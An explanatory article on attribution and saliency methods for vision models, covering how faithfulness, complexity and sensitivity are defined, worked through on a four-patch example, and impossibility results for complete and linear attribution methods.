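# Choosing explanation methods for vision models, and measuring whether explanations reflect the model's reasoning

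## What explanation methods for vision models show, and what faithfulness means

Image classifiers sort photographs, medical scans and factory images into categories without giving reasons. Researchers have built many methods that supply a reason afterwards, usually as a heatmap over the image. An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output, and a saliency map shows those scores as colours. The methods often give different explanations for the same prediction. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 methods and names three criteria by which researchers usually judge an explanation. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model does, sensitivity is how much it changes when the image barely changes, and complexity is how widely it spreads its scores. Faithfulness matters most,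 because a stable and concise heatmap is of no use if it misrepresents what the model does.

### The models

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. A model for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically has 1,000 classes, so a picture of a gazelle yields 1,000 scores, and the score for "gazelle" should be the highest. An explanation usually concerns one of these scores, for example by showing which pixels raised the score for "gazelle".

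Most vision models are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, and in every layer each vector draws information from all the others through attention, a set of weights that sum to one. The model computes the class scores from the final state of the class token. Convolutional layers are built to combine neighbouring values, whereas a transformer must learn the spatial relations between patches from data.

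### How the methods assign scores

The oldest approach uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map of these weights. The maps tend to look noisy, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

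A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change only, and this can mislead. Take a model with a single input, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1 the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although nothing except $x$ could have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this case to motivate Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. The baseline is a stand-in for "no information", such as an all-black image. Pixel $i$ receives the score

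$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a baseline of 0, the example above now gives $x$ a score of 1, the full change in output. In general the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness, and between 20 and 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

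A drawback of Integrated Gradients is that its attributions depend on the baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background receives no credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a simpler example. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to $x_2$ if the baseline is (1, 0). Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines. Expected Gradients reduces this dependence by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data.

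Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a method for convolutional networks that works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For a chosen class, it averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In two networks common at the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the image. Such a map can locate a cat, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes led to the label "tiger cat".

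Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the pixels by working backward through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) derives a version in which each unit passes its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The total stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels. Many ways of dividing the score meet this requirement. The paper constructs one that gives every pixel the same sign, so it cannot show some pixels counting for the class and others against it.

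Other methods need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion, used by Zeiler and Fergus (2013) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slides a patch across the image and maps the drop in the classifier's score at each position. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. It then fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on these altered images, giving the most weight to those closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as each superpixel's score. Because the formula considers only which superpixels are present, it cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

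SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, scores each part of an image by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If the parts of a blank image are restored one at a time, the Shapley value of a part is the average change in the class score when that part is restored, over all possible orders. Calculating this exactly for $d$ parts takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 parts. A common practical version therefore samples some of the combinations of parts and fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does.

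Attention weights can also serve as scores in vision transformers. The simplest map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in a single layer. Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*) combines all the layers. Each layer has several parallel sets of weights, called heads, which rollout averages into one matrix $A$. It then forms $\tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$ for each layer and multiplies these matrices across layers. The identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that carries each patch's vector past the layer unchanged. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*) object that attention weights are only part of what a layer computes, and that rollout mixes evidence for the answer with evidence against it. Their method weights each layer's attention by its gradient and its relevance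 for a chosen class before multiplying across layers.

### Maps for one class and maps for any class

An explanation map is class-specific if it changes with the class being explained, and class-agnostic if it doesn't. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and its map for "boxer" covers only the dog. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gives nearly identical maps for the two classes. Rollout is class-agnostic because its formula contains no class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes it as an estimate of each patch's contribution to the class token, regardless of which class scores highest.

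Many gradient methods fall in between. Their formulas include the class, but Chefer and colleagues observe that in practice SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients return similar maps for different classes. Smilkov and colleagues had reported that SmoothGrad separates two objects in one picture better than rival methods, which they judged by eye after subtracting one class's map from the other's. The two findings are compatible because subtraction brings out small differences between similar maps.

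The distinction determines which questions a user can answer with a map. If a transformer labels a husky "Shih Tzu", rollout gives the same map for the wrong label as for the right one. Even a class-specific map normally helps answer only "why husky?". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates that question from "why husky and not Shih Tzu?". Fur may be good evidence that a dog is a husky but useless for telling it from a Shih Tzu if both breeds have it.

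### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find lesions in chest scans. Most of the sick patients went through one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of its images. The model comes to rely on the mark, a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with disease. The correct heatmap for this model highlights the corner, even though that looks like a malfunction. A radiologist would think a heatmap highlighting the lesion looks right, but it would misrepresent what the model relies on.

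The first heatmap is plausible and the second is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies equally to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is only plausible may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a prediction about reoffending for its real basis. In the hospital, the heatmap on the lesion would persuade staff to keep a model that fails at the next site. This risk is realistic, since Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model was meant to predict.

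Jacovi and Goldberg derive a strict rule from this distinction: human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only rate plausibility. Better performance by users isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. The rule doesn't apply to an experimenter who has planted the scanner mark and so knows what the model relies on. It does hold for ordinary models, and it also counts against scoring a heatmap by its overlap with a box that someone drew around the object, because the model may use evidence outside the box. In a butterfly photograph shown by Sundararajan and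 colleagues, for example, Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf, which may well have contributed to the answer.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, so they ask only that LIME match the model's behaviour close to the image being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any simplification must fail on some inputs, so if one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. It is therefore more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and images than whether it is faithful at all.

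### Why nobody can simply check

People want an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its answer, so they also have nothing to check the explanation against. Smilkov and colleagues faced this problem with gradient maps, where scattered bright pixels might be a defect of the method or might be pixels the network really depends on. They give some evidence for a defect by showing that the gradient at a single pixel fluctuates sharply between two images that look the same to a person. But they mainly compare methods by whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background, which tests plausibility.

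Numerical tests have the same difficulty. Suppose someone blacks out the pixels that a method scored highest and the model's confidence hardly changes. The method may have picked the wrong pixels. The model may behave oddly, for instance by keeping its answer on almost no evidence. Or the test may be at fault, because an image with blacked-out pixels is out-of-distribution, unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished these three causes, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that one can prove a method has.

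Even full knowledge of the function would not determine every score, partly because "contribution" has more than one reasonable meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, which sets the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

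Without an answer key, researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, all of them open to doubt:

- Two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs when its decisions on them are similar. Tests of sensitivity rest on this, although a model could reach one label for two near-identical images by different routes.
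- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. Heatmaps need this, and so do tests that erase the high-scoring parts. It fails if either of two eyes is enough for the label "face", since erasing one eye then changes nothing.

### Two senses of "the model's reasoning"

The first of these assumptions is ambiguous because "reasoning" can mean two things. It can mean which inputs control the output, that is, how the score would change if a given patch were different, or it can mean which internal computation produced the output. For example, a network that doubles its input and one that triples its input and then subtracts the original input always give the same output, so their reasoning is the same in the first sense but different in the second.

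Sundararajan and colleagues side with the first sense. They require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive equal attributions. They argue that training can settle on either of two sets of weights for accidental reasons, such as the random starting point, and that an explanation should not depend on such accidents. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet the requirement, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP to the list. Occlusion and LIME also meet it because they use only the model's outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show by counterexample that layer-wise relevance propagation does not meet it in general, though Sarpong and Commey say its standard rules do on particular architectures.

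Whether it is a fault for an explanation method to ignore a network's layers depends on the question. The hospital wants to know if the scanner mark changes the diagnosis. It doesn't need information about the layers for this, because two networks with identical outputs will fail in the same way at the next site. An engineer who wants to repair the network by editing its layers needs to know where in the network the mark has its effect, and a method that ignores the layers can't show this.

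Attention rollout fits the second sense only loosely. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* favours it for transformers, arguing that attention weights are part of the route by which information reaches the class token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) more cautiously says that the product of attention matrices describes the flow encoded in those matrices, and that the vectors inside the network need not evolve in the same way. A rollout map can therefore accurately summarise the attention weights and still be a poor guide to which patches control the answer.

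## How faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity are defined and computed

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity in the same notation, and later work has reused all three definitions. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an image $x$ with $n$ parts, which may be pixels or patches. An attribution method $g$ gives part $i$ the score $g(f,x)_i$, or $\phi_i$ for short.

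The formulas are easy to check by hand on a very small model with four input patches and output $0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d$. Each patch equals 1, so the output is 1, and the baseline value for each patch is 0. Setting patch $a$ to its baseline lowers the output by 0.6, $b$ by 0.3, $c$ by 0.1, and $d$ by 0. Map A scores the patches (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), which equal these drops. Map B scores them (1, 0, 0, 0), and a uniform map gives each patch 0.25.

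### Faithfulness as a correlation

According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), an explanation should identify every image region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Otherwise, people may act on wrong conclusions about the model, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*.

Bhatt and colleagues test this by removing parts of the input. They pick a set $S$ of parts, replace those parts with baseline values and record how far the output drops. They also add up the scores that the map gave to the same parts. After repeating this for many sets of equal size, they correlate the two lists:

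$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\operatorname{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f\big(x_{[S=\bar{x}]}\big)\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the baseline, and $x_{[S=\bar{x}]}$ is the image with the parts in $S$ set to their baseline values and everything else unchanged. The correlation is 1 if the drops increase linearly with the summed scores, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if the drops decrease linearly with them.

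With the patches taken one at a time, map A's scores equal the drops, so its correlation is 1. For map B, the scores and the drops both average 0.25. The scores differ from that average by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the drops by 0.35, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.25. The products of these paired differences add up to 0.35. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.21}$, the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.88. The uniform map's correlation is undefined because its scores don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero.

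Removing patches in pairs gives the same values here because the effects of the patches add up. In a real network they interact, so the size of the sets matters. Bhatt and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with set size until the sets were large enough to contain all the informative features. An image cut into 196 patches has about $10^{27}$ different sets of 20, which is too many to try, so researchers usually estimate faithfulness from random sets.

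The baseline can matter even more. Bhatt and colleagues compared six methods on hospital records, replacing 20 features at a time. The plain gradient ranked last with a baseline of zero (correlation 0.28) and first with the training average as the baseline (0.63), although the model and the explanations were the same. These experiments used tabular data, and the paper's only image example concerns complexity, so the definitions had little testing on vision models before researchers applied them there.

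Correlation also stays the same when the same amount is added to every score. If a method adds 1 to each score in map A, the result is (1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 1), which still has a correlation of 1. But the new map gives a fifth of the total credit to patch $d$, which the model ignores.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. They wanted to allow changes other than setting parts to one fixed baseline, and they note that a correlation is harder to optimise. Their measure, infidelity, treats the map as a prediction of how the output will change:

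$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random change to the image, with $I_i$ the amount subtracted from part $i$. The first term is the drop in the model's output that the map predicts, and the second is the actual drop. $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages over many such changes, and lower values are better. The formula treats $\phi_i$ as an effect per unit of change, like a gradient. Integrated Gradients already multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so Yeh and colleagues adjust the formula for such methods and compare methods only within each group.

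In the example, removing one patch at a time gives map A an infidelity of 0. Map B's errors are 0.4, −0.3, −0.1 and 0, and their squares average 0.065. The shifted map has an error of 1 for every patch and scores 1, so infidelity penalizes the shift, which correlation did not. But the uniform map scores 0.053, slightly better than map B, although it contains no information about which patch matters. Two metrics for the same criterion can therefore rank the same maps differently.

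Which method scores best depends largely on which changes the tester applies. Suppose the only change is to replace the whole image with the baseline. The output then drops by 1, and any map whose scores sum to 1 has an infidelity of 0, including the uniform map. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that with a single fixed baseline, minimising infidelity is the same as satisfying completeness. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one pixel at a time, occlusion for removing one pixel at a time, and Shapley values for removing random subsets of pixels drawn with a particular weighting.

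For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because when scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours still carry most of the missing information. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also uses connected regions, about the size of object parts, and treats its scores as valid only for that procedure, because every way of changing the image introduces its own bias. Yeh and colleagues tried a baseline with random noise added, a version that *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) later judged unreliable on models that read documents.

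Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so its values are not comparable across models. Yeh and colleagues report an infidelity of about 16 for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.25 on ImageNet, but this difference does not mean the gradient is more faithful on ImageNet.

To check that infidelity means something to people, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption beside each picture. One model relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people used explanations to guess which half the model relied on. They were right 88% of the time with a map built to minimise infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The paper concludes that infidelity generally agrees with human performance. The gap between the best map and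 the rest is large, but each method received only 32 answers, so the other three, all close to chance, differ by at most two answers. The best map also had an advantage, because the changes used to build it removed one half of the image, and people had to judge which half mattered.

### Complexity and sparseness

Bhatt and colleagues want low complexity because people cannot process much information at once. An explanation that uses every feature may be faithful and still too hard to understand. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want to know the few factors that mattered.

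The formula first turns the scores into shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and then takes the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad \mu_C = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. Map A's entropy is $0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30$, or about 0.90. Map B has the minimum of 0, and the uniform map has the maximum, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy ranges from 0 to $\ln n$, as *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) notes.

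Since the maximum depends on $n$, maps of different resolutions are hard to compare. For example, enlarging a 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels by repeating each value 256 times raises the entropy by $\ln 256$, about 5.5, although the picture looks the same. Saifullah and colleagues avoid this by summing every method's scores within image patches before comparing complexity.

A common alternative is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Chalasani and colleagues apply it to the absolute scores as a measure of sparseness, the opposite of complexity. *H-Sets* (2026) gives the formula as

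$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}\cdot\frac{n - k + 0.5}{n}$$

where $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score. A value of 0 means that all scores are equal, and a value near 1 means that one part has nearly all the credit. Map A gets 0.50, map B 0.75 and the uniform map 0. Map B cannot do better, because the highest possible value is $1 - 1/n$, which approaches 1 only when there are many parts.

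Neither formula uses pixel positions, so shuffling a heatmap's pixels leaves both values unchanged. A compact patch on a bird's head and the same scores scattered over the sky count as equally simple. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy, though convenient to compute, may not match what people find complex.

The model and the images also affect these numbers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most of each image is black, so even an ordinary model can have sparse maps. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report changes in the Gini index rather than its level. They found that, with the same attribution methods, adversarial training, which teaches a model on images altered to mislead it, raised the index by 0.06 to 0.08 on three image sets and lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Complexity scores can therefore be used to compare methods only if the model and the images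 are the same.

### Maximum and average sensitivity

Bhatt and colleagues argue that if two inputs are close together and the model's outputs for them are similar, their explanations should be similar too. Subhash and colleagues add that users tend to apply an explanation to similar-looking inputs, and are misled if the explanation for those inputs would be different. An unstable method is also easier to manipulate. For example, someone could alter a medical scan imperceptibly so that the diagnosis stays the same but the heatmap moves away from the tumour.

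Let $N_r$ be the set of neighbours $z$ that lie within a distance $r$ of $x$ and receive the same prediction. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation among these neighbours, and average sensitivity is the mean change:

$$\mu_M = \max_{z \in N_r} D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,z)\big), \qquad \mu_A = \int_{z \in N_r} D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,z)\big)\, P_x(z)\, dz$$

$D$ is a distance between two explanations, and $P_x(z)$ is the weight given to each neighbour. Bhatt and colleagues use Euclidean distance for $D$, and measure the distance between inputs by the largest difference in any one feature. They first scale every explanation to length 1. Without this scaling, halving all of a method's scores would halve its sensitivity.

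In the four-patch example, Integrated Gradients gives the scores $0.6a$, $0.3b$, $0.1c$ and 0. These scores match map A when every patch equals 1. If each patch may change by up to 0.1, the scores change by at most 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0, so the unscaled maximum sensitivity is $\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.01^2}$, about 0.07. A method that returns the uniform map for every image has a sensitivity of zero.

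Bhatt and colleagues take their neighbours from the training data. This works for short tables, but two photographs in a data set are almost never close enough to count as neighbours, so tests on images create neighbours by adding small amounts of noise. The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues suits these tests because it measures the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within distance $r$. It doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, so a method can score badly for changing its explanation when the model's prediction has also changed. Yeh and colleagues prefer it to a related measure that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the image, because that ratio can grow without limit in common networks.

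In practice, average and maximum sensitivity are both estimated from a few random samples. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, used ten per image, and computing average sensitivity for one slow method still took about 22 hours with five parallel jobs. Ten samples can give an unbiased estimate of the average, but the largest of the ten changes can only match or fall below the true maximum. The average describes typical behaviour better, but the maximum is still useful where one bad failure matters.

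High sensitivity can come from the model rather than the explanation method. If the model reacts strongly to small changes in the input, a faithful explanation may have to change as well. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for one-layer networks with common loss functions, training the model to have stable Integrated Gradients is equivalent to adversarial training. A low sensitivity score can therefore reflect a stable model as much as a good method.

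### How a poor map can score well

The table also includes a map that gives all the credit to patch $d$, the only patch with no effect. For sensitivity, map A comes from Integrated Gradients, and map B comes from a rule that credits only the patch with the largest contribution, which remains $a$ for all the neighbours. The uniform and wrong-patch maps are the same for every image.

| Map | Scores | Correlation | Infidelity | Entropy | Gini index | Maximum sensitivity |
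|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Map B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.25 each | undefined | 0.053 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wrong patch | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.63 | 0.365 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The wrong-patch map has the best possible complexity and sensitivity even though it is wrong. Map A describes the model perfectly but scores worse on both. Complexity and sensitivity are therefore useful mainly for choosing among maps that are already reasonably faithful. Faithfulness also needs more than one metric, because the shifted map would pass if correlation were the only one used.

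With real models too, an explanation can score well on sensitivity without being faithful, and the reverse. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always minimises sensitivity. Stassin and colleagues tested this by using the same blurred central spot as the explanation for every image, and it ranked best on both maximum and average sensitivity. On ImageNet, the map that Yeh and colleagues built to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity in their comparison, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33.

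Some criteria provably conflict, but improving one does not always harm another. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the plain gradient on ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 and infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. Across their data sets and base methods, smoothing lowered both measures or left them about the same. Bhatt and colleagues combine several explanations into one to lower complexity or sensitivity.

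### Other criteria, and other meanings of "sensitivity"

Researchers also judge explanations in ways that these formulas leave out:

- Localisation is how much of the map falls inside a box or outline around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports it alongside faithfulness, as a complement and not a substitute.
- Response to randomised weights is how much the map changes when a tester replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. A map that depends on the model should change.
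- Axioms, such as completeness, are a matter of proof rather than measurement.
- Contrastivity, one of five criteria in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), is how much the map changes when the prediction changes.
- Homogeneity, in the survey by Subhash and colleagues, is whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as women and men.

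Deletion and insertion, which remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, are further tests of faithfulness.

"Sensitivity" has several meanings, and in some papers high sensitivity is good. Sarpong and Commey list two sensitivity axioms. Sensitivity-(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sensitivity-(b) requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output. The survey by Subhash and colleagues describes sensitivity-n, a strict form of faithfulness that requires the scores of every set of $n$ features to add up exactly to the drop in output when those features are removed. The survey also covers sensitivity to the model's weights, which should be high, and sensitivity to a method's own settings, such as the amount of noise in SmoothGrad, which should be low.

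## What can be proved about the limits of explanation methods

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms instead of empirical tests, and other researchers later used those axioms to prove what explanation methods cannot do. Such a proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, so how much it matters for vision depends on whether trained image classifiers meet them.

### Completeness and linearity

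Under completeness, the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. SHAP usually averages over many training images instead of using one baseline, so Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, state the axiom for a distribution $\mu$ of baselines:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

The second axiom, linearity, applies to models whose features do not interact. If $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, then feature $j$ must receive the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms.

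Completeness is attractive because it makes the scores account for the whole output. Linearity keeps a feature's score from depending on unrelated parts of the model. In simple cases, the two axioms determine the scores. For the four-patch model $0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d$, linearity lets us treat each patch separately and completeness fixes each patch's score, so the only possible map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0).

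People often infer more from the scores than the axioms guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness itself overly restrictive and shows that requiring it without a baseline leads to a contradiction. It keeps linearity and starts from indicator functions, simple models for which the right explanation seems clear. It then adds up their explanations to explain more complicated models.

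### The same score for opposite behaviour

Let $t$ be the brightness of one patch, with baseline 0 and actual value 1, and compare two models:

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The patch is the only feature, so completeness requires its score to equal the difference between these outputs. Every complete method therefore gives the patch a score of 1 in both models. For $g$, Integrated Gradients computes this score by averaging the slope, $3 - 4t$, over $t$ from 0 to 1.

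At the input, however, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. Brightening the patch to 1.1 raises the output of $f$ to 1.1 and lowers the output of $g$ to 0.88. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the output.

A patch can also score zero when the output is sensitive to it near the input. The model $t - t^2$ outputs 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the patch scores 0, yet at the input the output falls as fast as that of $g$. Models that behave identically near the input can also receive different scores. For example, a model that equals $t$ from 0.5 upward and $9t - 4$ below that is the same as $f$ near the input, but its output at the baseline is −4, so the patch scores 5.

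### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours, A or B, a model shows when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value. Behaviour A might be "the output rises" and B "the output falls". The user sees only the scores and follows some rule for answering, which may include tossing a coin. Let $p_A$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model with behaviour A, and $p_B$ the same for B. For any complete and linear method,

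$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets $p_A = p_B = 0.5$, which already reaches this limit.

The proof extends the example above. For any local behaviour and any score $s$, we can build a model that depends only on feature $j$ and has that behaviour within $\delta$ of the input. Farther away, we adjust the model so that its average output over the baselines is exactly $s$ below its output at the input. Linearity and completeness then give feature $j$ the score $s$ and every other feature 0. Building one such model for A and one for B, with the same $s$, produces two models with identical explanations. If the user's rule gives "A" for that explanation with probability $q$, it is correct for the first model with probability $q$ and for the second with probability $1 - q$.

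The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline's values for it must lie outside the range the user asks about, as they do for a bright pixel with an all-black baseline. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the constructed ones, which need only two linear pieces outside that range. Large enough networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, can reproduce any such function. Linear models are not rich enough, and the methods give correct answers for them. The theorem still holds when the model's steepness is limited. It also covers averaging over many baselines, as Expected Gradients does, because it allows $\mu$ to be any distribution.

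The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients do distinguish $f$ from $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. But the gradient fails for larger changes, as in the earlier example of an output that rises to 1 and then stays flat.

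### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the question is whether changing a pixel by up to 5% of its range can change the output by at least 0.01. If the output can't change faster than the pixel does, their formula implies that a random change in that range will detect an existing effect with a probability of at least 0.4. Five random changes will detect it more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

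The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance per trial falls to $0.4^{10}$, about one in ten thousand, and the same guarantee across every combination of small changes takes roughly 20,000 runs. The hospital with the scanner mark only needs to check whether removing the mark changes the diagnosis, which takes two runs per scan.

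Integrated Gradients can also be used to answer the hospital's question, if the baseline is the same scan without the mark. Only pixels in the mark can then get nonzero scores, and by completeness those scores add up to the mark's exact effect. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns small changes around the image, not the total difference from a baseline. But running the model on the two scans already gives that total, so Integrated Gradients adds only a breakdown by pixel.

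### What worst-case proofs leave open about trained networks

The theorem compares the least favourable models in a class, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this by proving an average-case result for the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For baselines in a certain range, the sign of any complete and linear score at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Failures therefore also occur in models that were not contrived to produce them, though these polynomials are very different from image classifiers.

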